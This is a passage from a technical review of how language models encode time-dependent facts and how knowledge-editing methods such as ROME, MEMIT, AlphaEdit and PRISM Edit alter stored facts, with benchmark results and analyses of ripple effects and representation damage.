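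| Model | Gap recovered by the subject's own vector (%) | Gap recovered by the shared offset (%) | Share of the effect explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 8 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 | 8 | 25 |
| Ministral 8B | 38 | 10 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24 | −1 | 0 |

The gap is the difference between the two years in how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other. A general signal for the year explains at most about a quarter of this gap. Most of it is specific to the subject, so the weights must contain some association between that subject, the answer and the period. This association comes close to an implicit validity period, but it is still far from start and end dates that someone could look up, and TimeStress found that such associations are often loose.

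The relation then determines what the last token takes from the subject's vector. When Niwa and colleagues removed the contribution of the heads most sensitive to the relation, the model's first choice changed for 52 to 67 per cent of prompts. Removing that of the heads most sensitive to the year changed it for only 2 to 5 per cent, fewer than for randomly chosen heads. This is consistent with the evidence for temporal heads, because the experiment removed only what the heads copied from the subject to the last token, whereas temporal heads seem to act earlier, connecting the year with the subject.

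On the direct route, attention brings information about the year to the last token, but this information doesn't favour an answer until the MLP layers there, mainly the upper ones, turn it into a preference for a club. The researchers took the difference between what attention copied from the year in the two runs, and added it to the run with the other year. This recovered 37 to 49 per cent of the gap between the two answers, but only 1 per cent or less when they froze the MLP layers at the last token. On this route, MLP layers therefore both store the facts and select among them, so selection can't be attributed to attention heads alone.

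The two routes work in parallel. Niwa and colleagues measured how much the year helped with only one route open at a time, and the two gains added up to within 7 per cent of the gain with both open. Weakening the route through the subject didn't strengthen the direct one. For about three-quarters or more of the prompts that at least one route helped, each route helped on its own.

How much each route contributes depends on the question. For questions about the office someone held, the route through the subject supplied 64 to 75 per cent of the combined gain in all four models. For questions about an athlete's team, it supplied only 20 to 46 per cent. Editing the subject's vector to correct a date could therefore work better for politicians than for athletes, though Niwa and colleagues didn't try this.

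All of the prompts were in English and began with the year. The order matters because attention only runs from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Cristiano Ronaldo, in 2010, played for", the subject comes before the year, so its vector can't contain information about 2010, and the route through the subject would have to disappear or change. The results also come from one dataset and from models with seven to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

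### A stated year, the current year and a lasting fact

Together, the two studies suggest that a model stores lasting and changing facts with largely the same components, but uses partly separate routes when the prompt includes a date. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Niwa and colleagues studied only facts that change, so their results don't directly show whether permanent facts share the same storage. The main evidence for shared storage is that whole MLP layers appeared in both kinds of circuit in older models.

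Questions that state a year are also easier to answer than the ones most users ask. "Who does Ronaldo play for?" names no year, so the model has to treat some date as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that the present year implied by a model's grammar can differ from the year it gives when asked directly. Given "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was", and for a late enough year it switches to "is" or "will". In 13 models that had received only their main training, this switch came on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The year that models gave when asked directly became consistent only after instruction tuning.

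The year a model states and the year at which its verbs switch tense behave very differently when a developer tries to change them. Researchers tuned a small model, OLMo 2 1B, with a standing instruction that stated the current year, then varied that year. The model gave the new date correctly for 94.6 per cent of 351 target years, but its verbs switched tense at the target year for only 1.7 per cent. Some larger models did better, including one version of Qwen3.5 that switched tense at the right year for 53 per cent of the targets.

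Interventions also point to separate mechanisms. In OLMo 2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a single direction at the last token of the year controlled the tense. Swapping its value between two prompts made the model use the tense that suited the other prompt's year. For direct questions about the current year, they found no location that was consistent across wordings.

Telling a model today's date may therefore change the date it reports without changing everything that depends on that date. It is less clear how much this changes the facts the model gives, since these experiments measured verb tense and not clubs or office holders. The experiment that *ViAdminShift* cites suggests that a date in the prompt can help select a stored fact even if it has little effect on tense.

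Knowing whether a fact will last is a separate ability, and asking about a stated year or the current year doesn't test it. A model could pick a footballer's correct club for 2010 and for 2020 without any information about whether footballers tend to move. An answer that stays the same when the year changes doesn't show that the fact is lasting either, because the same would happen with a job that hasn't changed yet, like that of Anna's colleague.

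A better test would be to move a fact's activation along the direction that a probe like MuLan's uses to separate changeable facts from unchanging ones. Researchers could then see whether the model becomes more likely to write "currently", express doubt or search for a newer answer. If its behaviour changed more than it did when they moved the activation in a random direction, that would be evidence that the model uses information about whether a fact can change. The interventions on dated prompts did not include this test.

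## Changing one fact in the weights

Patching an activation changes a model's answer only in a single run, so a lasting change requires altering the weights. Retraining a large model after every transfer or election would be too expensive. In knowledge editing, researchers instead try to change one fact with a small, targeted alteration to the weights, while leaving other facts intact. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 in the same paper as causal tracing.

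### ROME as an algorithm

ROME treats the second weight matrix of one MLP layer as a linear memory, like the one that held Anna's employer and birthplace. Moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer. Meng and colleagues took one from the middle region where causal tracing had found the largest average effects. In GPT-J, the default is layer 6.
2. Compute the key. The model reads "Space Needle" after a number of short random texts. Each time, the researchers record the vector that enters the layer's second matrix at the last token of the name. The average of these vectors is the key, k\*.
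3. Optimize a value. Gradient descent looks for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The weights stay fixed during this step.
4. Insert the pair. A single update to the weights stores v\* under k\*:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

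Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

W is the matrix before the edit, and v\* − Wk\* is the desired output minus the current one. C is the covariance matrix of the keys, the sum of kkᵀ over all the keys k in the memory. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by the inverse, C⁻¹, turns the update away from directions that many other keys use. The division in Λ scales the update so that W_new returns exactly v\* for k\*.

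### The correction with two keys and with three

The earlier rewrite of Anna's employer had no such correction, and 60 per cent of the change leaked into her birthplace. The keys were k₁ = (1, 0) for the employer and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for the birthplace. With both keys in the covariance matrix,

C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ, and C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −0.75)

The share of the change that reaches k₂ is now 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The hospital replaces the bank, and Leeds keeps its full lead.

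Now add a third fact with the key k₃ = (0, 1), perhaps a colleague's birthplace. This key is orthogonal to k₁, so the uncorrected rewrite would not have touched it. With all three keys in C, C⁻¹k₁ becomes (0.82, −0.24). Dividing by 0.82, so that k₁ still gets the whole change, gives these leaks:

| Keys included in C | Leak to k₂ | Leak to k₃ |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.60 | 0 |
| k₁ and k₂ | 0 | −0.75 |
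| k₁, k₂ and k₃ | 0.37 | −0.29 |

The correction can't bring both leaks to zero, because three keys can't be linearly independent in two dimensions. Here k₁ = (k₂ − 0.8k₃)/0.6, so any update that left the outputs for k₂ and k₃ unchanged would leave Anna's employer unchanged too. The formula instead minimizes the sum of the squared leaks. If the Wikipedia sample misses a key, the correction can harm that fact more than an uncorrected update would, as the middle row shows.

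The example overstates what ROME's covariance correction can protect. In "Anna works at" and "Anna was born in", the relation comes after her name, so the key at her name is the same. The relation enters the edit only through v\*. In such prompts, the covariance correction therefore can't protect Anna's birthplace from an edit to her employer. That protection has to come from the penalty in step 3 and from later layers that extract only the part of the value relevant to the prompt.

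### Many edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. For each layer it computes a single update for the whole batch:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes that those keys still need. C₀ is the covariance of the old keys, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old facts count. ROME stores its one fact exactly, while this formula balances errors in the new facts against errors in the old ones. In the three-key example, with k₂ and k₃ as old facts of equal weight, the formula would make 82 per cent of the change to Anna's employer and leak 0.30 and −0.24 to the other two facts.

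MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, on the theory that smaller changes do less damage. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

AlphaEdit replaces the balance with a restriction. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, first collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts that they want to preserve. They then find the directions in which these keys have almost no extent, and build a matrix P that removes everything else from an update. If a preserved key k has no component in the remaining directions, then

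(W + ΔP)k = Wk

and the edit can't alter the output for k. A further term in the objective protects facts that earlier edits inserted.

P would keep the direction (0.8, −0.6) if it had to preserve only k₂ in the example, and the edit would not change Leeds. If it also had to preserve k₃, it would remove every direction in the plane, and AlphaEdit could not make any edit. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but the keys of 100,000 facts rarely leave any direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore keep directions whose eigenvalue, a measure of how much the preserved keys use them, is below 0.01. This makes edits possible but protects the preserved facts only approximately.

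### The usual scores

Researchers usually score an edit in three ways. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt. Generalization is success on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, also called locality, is the share of answers to other prompts that stay correct. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, researchers might test specificity by asking the model what sport Kobe Bryant plays.

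How an edit is scored depends on the dataset. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, contains false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. CounterFact tests specificity on similar subjects that share the original answer. The older zsRE dataset requires the new answer to be the model's most probable answer, but it tests specificity on a randomly chosen fact, which Meng and colleagues consider a poor way to detect damage.

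| Method and model | Dataset and number of edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL (2022) | CounterFact, one at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 78.1 → 75.4 |
| ROME, GPT-J (2022) | CounterFact, one at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 83.0 → 78.9 |
| ROME, GPT-J (2022) | zsRE, 10,000 | 21.0 | 19.6 | 27.0 → 0.9 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J (2022) | zsRE, 10,000 | 96.7 | 89.7 | 27.0 → 26.6 |
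| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B (2024) | CounterFact, 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 89.5 → 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B (2024) | CounterFact, 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 89.5 → 67.9 |

The two datasets are scored too differently to compare with each other, but within each one the effect of making more edits is clear. ROME is nearly perfect for single edits but destroys the model's recall after 10,000. In the last two rows, where edits were made in sequence, AlphaEdit does far better than MEMIT. Its specificity still falls by more than 21 points, despite a proof that it leaves preserved facts unchanged. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and a neighbour of an edited subject may have a key outside the protected directions. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) links the wider damage from edits to distortion in how a model represents other entities.

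### Tracing and the best layer to edit

ROME chooses which layer to edit by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. If causal tracing locates individual facts, an edit should work best at the layer where tracing finds the fact being edited. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They used ROME to edit each fact at each of nine layers and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

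The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in this score. Adding the strength of the traced effect for each fact and layer raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, facts with a stronger traced effect were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13.

Part of the reason is that ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, with MEMIT and with fine-tuning. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a known fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

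They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same running sum. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling, because reordering a transformer's layers usually damages it badly. Hochman and colleagues later found a second set of layers for most facts, which makes this idea more plausible.

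Tracing and editing may also measure different things. Tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model during a run, while editing finds where a change most affects the answer. Tracing did help identify the right token, since edits work best at the last token of the subject. But a successful edit at layer 6 isn't evidence that the old fact was stored there. Even if birthplaces and football clubs were equally easy to edit at that layer, this wouldn't show that the model stores both in it.

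### Scores under a stricter test

An editing method's score depends heavily on how the test evaluates the model's answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had got wrong from three standard question-answering datasets, edited the right answers into the model, and asked the questions again. With Llama 2 7B Chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5 per cent on this test and about 96 per cent on the tests that editing researchers normally use.

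One question Yang and colleagues used is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the right answer is Horacio Coppola. The usual test uses teacher forcing, which means that it supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step. A model that would have begun with the wrong first name is still given "Horacio" and can earn credit for "Coppola", because the test gives partial credit for matching tokens. The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the right one, so any nonsense that would have followed doesn't affect the score. Yang and colleagues instead put instructions before the question, let the model write until it stopped by itself, and had another language model judge the result.

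| Method, on Llama 3 8B | Usual test (%) | Stricter test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 |

WISE and GRACE, which keep new facts in added memory modules, lost the most, mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then added wrong information. ROME lost about 30 points here but only 12 on CounterFact. The critique is therefore much more damaging to some methods than to others, which the average of 38.5 per cent hides.

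Sequential edits were less successful, with average success under the stricter test only about 10 per cent after 1,000 edits. The six methods in the single-edit comparison didn't include AlphaEdit, which was designed for long sequences of edits, so that average is weak evidence of how well it works.

### Fine-tuning and synthetic documents

Fine-tuning on the new fact is the obvious alternative, but early comparisons suggested that it damaged other facts. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on each CounterFact statement, the model always preferred the new answer, but it got only 10.3 per cent of the neighbouring facts right, down from 83 per cent. Fine-tuning did better in later tests. On Llama 2, it had the highest score of the six methods under the stricter test, at 61.1 per cent. With 10,000 zsRE facts in GPT-J, a version that limited changes to the weights reached an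 efficacy of 69.6 per cent, well above ROME but below MEMIT.

These versions train on a short statement of the fact. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, the developer instead has a language model write many different texts that take the new fact for granted, such as news reports and encyclopedia entries, and then trains the model being changed on them. That model learns the new fact much as it learned its other facts, from varied text.

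In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold facts implanted in this way. They checked whether a model used the fact in related reasoning, kept to it when challenged, and represented it like a genuine fact, as measured by linear probes. Facts implanted through synthetic documents often passed these tests, while those implanted through prompts or edits to particular weights did not. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle even after document training. A new head coach contradicts much less of what a model has learned than a new law of physics would, so it should be among the easier facts to implant. The reason would be its plausibility, though, and a false birthplace for an obscure person may be just as plausible, even though birthplaces don't change.

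### Lasting and changing facts under the same edit

None of the editing formulas includes a term for how lasting a fact is. ROME would use the same four steps to change the Space Needle's location as to change a team's head coach. The main reported scores combine all kinds of relations, so they don't show whether lasting and changing facts respond differently to editing. The updates that Fierro and colleagues tried don't show this either, because they were made through prompts and didn't change the weights.

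Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* with CRAFT, a dataset of real-world changes that they keep updating. It scores "temporal locality" and "common-sense locality" separately, and earlier editing methods rarely did well on all of its measures at once. The locality scores measure how an edit affects other facts, not whether a lasting fact is harder to rewrite than a changing one.

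It is hard to compare fairly how easily changeable and permanent facts can be edited, because a model may already have learned a real update. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports this problem in *MQuAKE-T*, a dataset of real changes. Before any edit, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answered 60.8 per cent of the dataset's two-step questions as if the update had already happened. Changes to permanent facts have to be invented, so real updates would look easier to make for a reason unrelated to permanence. Using invented answers for both kinds of fact would remove that advantage.

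### Keeping the old answer for past dates

An edit that changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump should leave Biden as the answer for 2023. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J with 8,820 facts whose answers had changed over time. They first checked that the model could recall each old answer. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer for the new period 99.99 per cent of the time, but the old answer for the old period only 2.4 per cent. With MEMIT, the figures were 99.7 and 2.2 per cent. The rates for the old period were this low even though the edit prompts for both methods included dates.

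The proposed remedy, METO, edits the old and new answers together, each with its dates. It also trains the model to predict the dates, so that it completes "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". METO raised the score for old answers to 20 per cent with ROME and 30 per cent with MEMIT, but MEMIT's score for new answers fell to 86 per cent.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, offer a reason why separate dated edits work poorly. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they compared the subject's vectors in prompts with different years. In layers 4 to 8, where they make their edits, the vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. An editor who wants one answer for 2023 and another for 2025 is therefore writing two values to almost the same key. For any update ΔW,

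‖ΔWk_new − ΔWk_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖

where the bars denote size. If the two keys are nearly equal, the right-hand side is small and the outputs must be nearly equal too.

Huang and colleagues call this a limit that no optimizer can overcome. That seems too strong, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.97 are still about 0.24 apart, and the bound grows with the size of the update. A large enough update could separate them, though it would put other facts at greater risk. Niwa and colleagues also found that the year changes the subject's vector enough to shift the answer.

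PRISM Edit avoids the problem by writing a single value that works for every date. The optimization in ROME's third step has one target answer, but PRISM Edit's has three: the new answer for a prompt with a recent year, the old answer for a prompt with an earlier year, and the new answer for a prompt without a year. The later layers, which already combine the subject with the date, must then select the right one. Huang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real changes since the start of 2023 and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name.

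| Method, on Llama 3 8B | New answer, recent year (%) | Old answer, earlier year (%) | New answer, no year (%) | Both dated answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 20.4 | 13.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 34.1 | 19.4 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 37.4 |

PRISM Edit scores highest on every measure of a benchmark built by its own developers, but it gets both dated answers right for only slightly more than a third of the facts. This share fell to 22.8 per cent when the developers replaced the real successors with invented ones, which couldn't have appeared in the model's training data.

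The unedited model gave only 15.7 per cent of the old answers correctly, so most of PRISM Edit's score for the past comes from adding old answers to the model rather than preserving ones it already had. The editor has to supply the old answer and a year in which it was true, which means keeping a dated record outside the model. So far the method has handled one old answer and one new one per fact, with dates given as years. A footballer with six former clubs would need a single value that gives the right club for seven periods, and Huang and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

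## What an edit does to other stored facts

The usual tests of specificity use questions about other subjects, such as Kobe Bryant after an edit to Michael Jordan's sport, so they miss most of the errors that can appear in answers about Jordan himself. The league he plays in should change along with his sport, but his birthplace should stay the same.

A ripple effect is any change that an edit causes in a model's other answers, whether or not it follows logically from the edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) used the term for changes that ought to follow, but many later papers also use it for damage. A good edit would produce all the changes that ought to follow and no others.

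### One transfer and its consequences

Suppose a model's training text ended just before Cristiano Ronaldo moved from Real Madrid to Juventus in 2018, and a developer edits the model to change his club to Juventus. After a perfect edit, the model would answer as follows.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit | Can the answer change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which club does Ronaldo play for? | Real Madrid | Juventus | Yes |
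| Which club does CR7 (his nickname) play for? | Real Madrid | Juventus | Yes |
| In which city does he work? | Madrid | Turin | Yes |
| In which league does he play? | La Liga | Serie A | Yes |
| Which national team does he captain? | Portugal | Portugal | Yes |
| Which club does Sergio Ramos play for? | Real Madrid | Real Madrid | Yes |
| Which club did Ronaldo play for in 2015? | Real Madrid | Real Madrid | No |
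| Where was Ronaldo born? | Funchal | Funchal | No |

Every answer that changes is time-sensitive, as in any update that reflects a real change in the world, because such changes don't alter lasting facts. Ronaldo's captaincy and Ramos's club are also time-sensitive, but this transfer doesn't affect them. A developer could therefore use a permanence label to decide to leave Funchal alone, but would need to know which facts depend on which to decide whether to update the captaincy. Correcting an error is different because it can change the stored answers for lasting facts. For example, if a model has the wrong birthplace for someone, correcting it may also change the country of birth.

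In practice, an edit can change too few facts or too many. If the model learned that Ronaldo lives in Madrid from sentences that never mention his club, changing the club would leave that association in place. The edit can also alter what the model has stored about his birthplace, because ROME uses the same key for his club and his birthplace when the prompt begins with his name.

### Early tests of what should follow

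Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to test both kinds of failure, using six criteria. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Four criteria cover changes that should follow:

- The new sibling should also have Prince as a sibling.
- The model should be able to combine the edit with facts about the new sibling, such as that person's profession.
- It should be able to reach the edit from another subject, as in a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
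- The edit should also apply to Prince's full name, Prince Rogers Nelson.

The other two cover what should stay. Tyka Nelson should still be his sister, and his mother should be the same person as before.

The dataset has 4,000 edits, with about 19 to 27 test questions each on average. Half of the edits come from recently modified Wikidata entries, and the rest are invented changes to random facts or to facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that relied on facts the model could already recall. Average accuracy was between 38 and 66 per cent. These are early results, from models released between 2019 and 2023.

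The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. MEND, the only method in the table not introduced earlier, trains a second network to turn gradients into edits.

| Test, on GPT-2 XL | MEND (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject stay correct | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Logical consequences | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Combining the edit with facts about the new answer | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
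| Reaching the edit from another subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

The first row matters most for lasting facts. After a single edit, GPT-2 XL lost more than 60 per cent of the tested facts about the same subject. It had recalled all of these facts before, and the edit should not have changed them. Larger models generally did better, but not always. For popular subjects, ROME preserved 50.8 per cent of such facts in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and only 20.6 per cent in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA.

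Models did worse on the logical consequences of an edit when its subject was popular. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy was 53.8 per cent for random subjects but 5.5 per cent for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a fact about someone famous. In 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, the model gave its original answer, as if it had not been edited, in only 20.5 per cent. It gave an evasive answer such as "unknown" in 45 per cent, and a wrong or unrelated one in the rest.

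*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an edited model also updates the facts that follow from the edit, using questions that require a chain of two to four facts. If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The larger of its two datasets, MQuAKE-CF, uses invented edits. One example makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves the University of Glasgow, his employer, to Beijing. The model should then answer that the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in Beijing. The other dataset, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 examples based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as new heads of government.

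Each example has three wordings, and Zhong and colleagues counted the example as correct if the model answered any of the three correctly. They also tried prompts that made the model write out its reasoning.

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled (%) | Chain questions (%) | Chain questions, reasoning written out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF, no edit | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MQuAKE-CF, ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
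| MQuAKE-CF, MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| MQuAKE-T, no edit | – | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| MQuAKE-T, ROME | 100.0 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MQuAKE-T, MEMIT | 100.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

After a ROME edit, GPT-J could recall every separate fact in the chain for 97.7 per cent of the MQuAKE-T examples, but it hardly ever combined them, so missing facts can't explain its collapse on that test. The location of the edit is one likely reason. ROME stores the new prime minister under a key for "United Kingdom", and the question about the prime minister's wife doesn't contain that name. If the edited fact comes second in a chain, its subject may not appear in the question. The model then has to work out the subject first, perhaps in layers above the one that ROME changed.

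GPT-J could follow such chains when the new fact was in its prompt. Zhong and colleagues also tested MeLLo, which keeps edits in a searchable list outside the weights and prompts the model to answer one step at a time. With one edit in the list, GPT-J got 85.9 per cent of the MQuAKE-T questions right. Putting the new fact in the prompt also beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA in the RippleEdits tests.

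### Scores since then

The best scores on MQuAKE-T are now much higher. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* presents a method that trains a model on how the new fact came to replace the old one, and reports 85.3 per cent on chain questions with Llama 3.1. It is unclear how much of that score is due to the edits, because Llama 3.1's training text probably already covered many of the changes.

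Progress on RippleEdits has been slower. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five editing methods to GPT-J. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. AlphaEdit, which protects a large sample of stored facts, made 66.8 per cent of the wanted changes but damaged 71.2 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. The lowest damage rate among the five methods was 54.5 per cent.

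Those figures describe facts close to the edit, so they don't show that an edit destroys most of what a model has learned. GPT-J is also an older model, from 2021, but the same study found that on the newer Llama 3 8B, other facts about the edited subject stayed correct only 36.1 per cent of the time with ROME and 55.7 per cent with AlphaEdit.

### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

A developer who knew in advance which facts an edit would disturb could check or protect them. Links between facts in a database might help predict which ones, but *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted effects come mainly from correlations inside the model. Researchers have since tried to measure directly how entangled two facts are.

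Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability lists how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. If two facts have similar gradients, a change to the weights that affects one should affect the other in a similar way. For facts x and y, with questions q and answers a, the measure is

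GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT. The measure correlated at up to 0.85 with how well related facts changed when they should have.

After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, a model might then give "Syria" as the language he speaks. Gradients also offered an explanation for this error. For such questions, the edited fact's gradient was more similar to the gradient for the edited answer, "Syria", than to the gradient for the right answer, "Arabic".

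For facts that should have stayed the same, however, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer's log-probability. They used the signed change, so rises and falls may have cancelled out. Their results support the claim that gradient similarity predicts wanted changes, but not that it predicts damage.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, use activations instead. Their measure, CLaRE, runs each fact's prompt through the unedited model and takes the activation h at the subject's last token. They read it at the last layer of the region where causal tracing finds the largest effects, such as layer 9 in GPT-J. The entanglement score is

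CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The researchers collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects, including some from MQuAKE and RippleEdits. For each of three models, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, they selected 1,000 pairs of facts. They edited one fact in each pair with each of five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and measured how much the model's output for the other fact shifted. The rank correlation between CLaRE and this shift was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

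The choice of pairs probably raised these correlations. Baser and colleagues picked pairs that a trial edit with AlphaEdit had disturbed by widely varying amounts. In a random sample, most pairs might have shifted by similarly small amounts, which would make them harder to rank. A second table, which they say covers the same pairs, gives lower correlations for Llama 3 (0.62 to 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88), and they don't explain the difference.

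A large disturbance also doesn't always mean a wrong answer. One of the two measures is the distance between the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens before and after the edit. Adding 0.1 to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 scores would produce a distance of about 22 without changing any probabilities. The other measure is the change in the log-probability of the original answer. If that answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the log-probability changes by 0.41, but the answer is still the most probable. If it falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and its only rival rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the log-probability changes by only 0.04, but the model now gives the wrong answer.

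The CLaRE score also depends on how the prompts are worded. Many of Baser and colleagues' prompts name the relation first, as in "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is". If a prompt starts with "Audrey Hepburn", nothing after her name can influence the activation at the name's last token. Her birthplace and her profession would then have a CLaRE score of exactly 1, and the score couldn't show which fact was more at risk from an edit.

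The scores still help find links that the topic wouldn't suggest. In one cluster of GPT-J facts with high mutual similarity, 87.9 per cent of the links were between different subjects. Hepburn's places of birth, death and burial were among the five facts with the most links, alongside the citizenships of Kate Winslet and Mark Wahlberg. Her birthplace scored above 0.7 with 1,222 other facts. Permanent facts therefore don't have their own region in these activations. However, a link is only a predicted risk, and Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

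### Representation shattering

One edit can harm many facts at once, and pairwise scores don't explain why. Nishi and colleagues studied this in a small artificial world in which they knew every fact. The same 2,048 entities appear in each of three rings, in a different random order in each. Each fact is that one entity is one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another in a given ring. They trained a two-layer transformer until it recalled 94 to 99 per cent of these facts. When they projected its activations onto a plane, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

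They then used ROME to move one entity's neighbour to a false position. To measure the damage, they computed the distance between the activations of every pair of entities, before and after the edit, and compared the two tables of distances:

R = ‖D_edited − D_original‖ / ‖D_original‖

where the bars denote the overall size of a table. If every distance stays the same, R is 0. The next table shows approximate averages for a ring that the edit should have left alone.

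| Distance between the true and the false neighbour | Recall lost (percentage points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 steps | 67 | 20.8 |
| 3 steps | 75 | 25.3 |
| 4 steps | 75 | 27.3 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion "representation shattering". Across edits that corrected the model's own mistakes, distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy. Even these corrections lowered recall by about 22 points on average. The losses were nearly the same in all three rings, although the rings have only their entities in common.

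The effect is far smaller in large models. A single ROME edit in GPT-J lowered specificity on CounterFact by about four points, not 67. A value of R above 20 also means that distances changed by more than 20 times their original size, so the edit may have overwhelmed a very small model. But Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the calendar, such as that August comes eight months after January. As the false month moved from one to three months away from the true one, the model's ring of months became more distorted and its score on a general reasoning test gradually fell.

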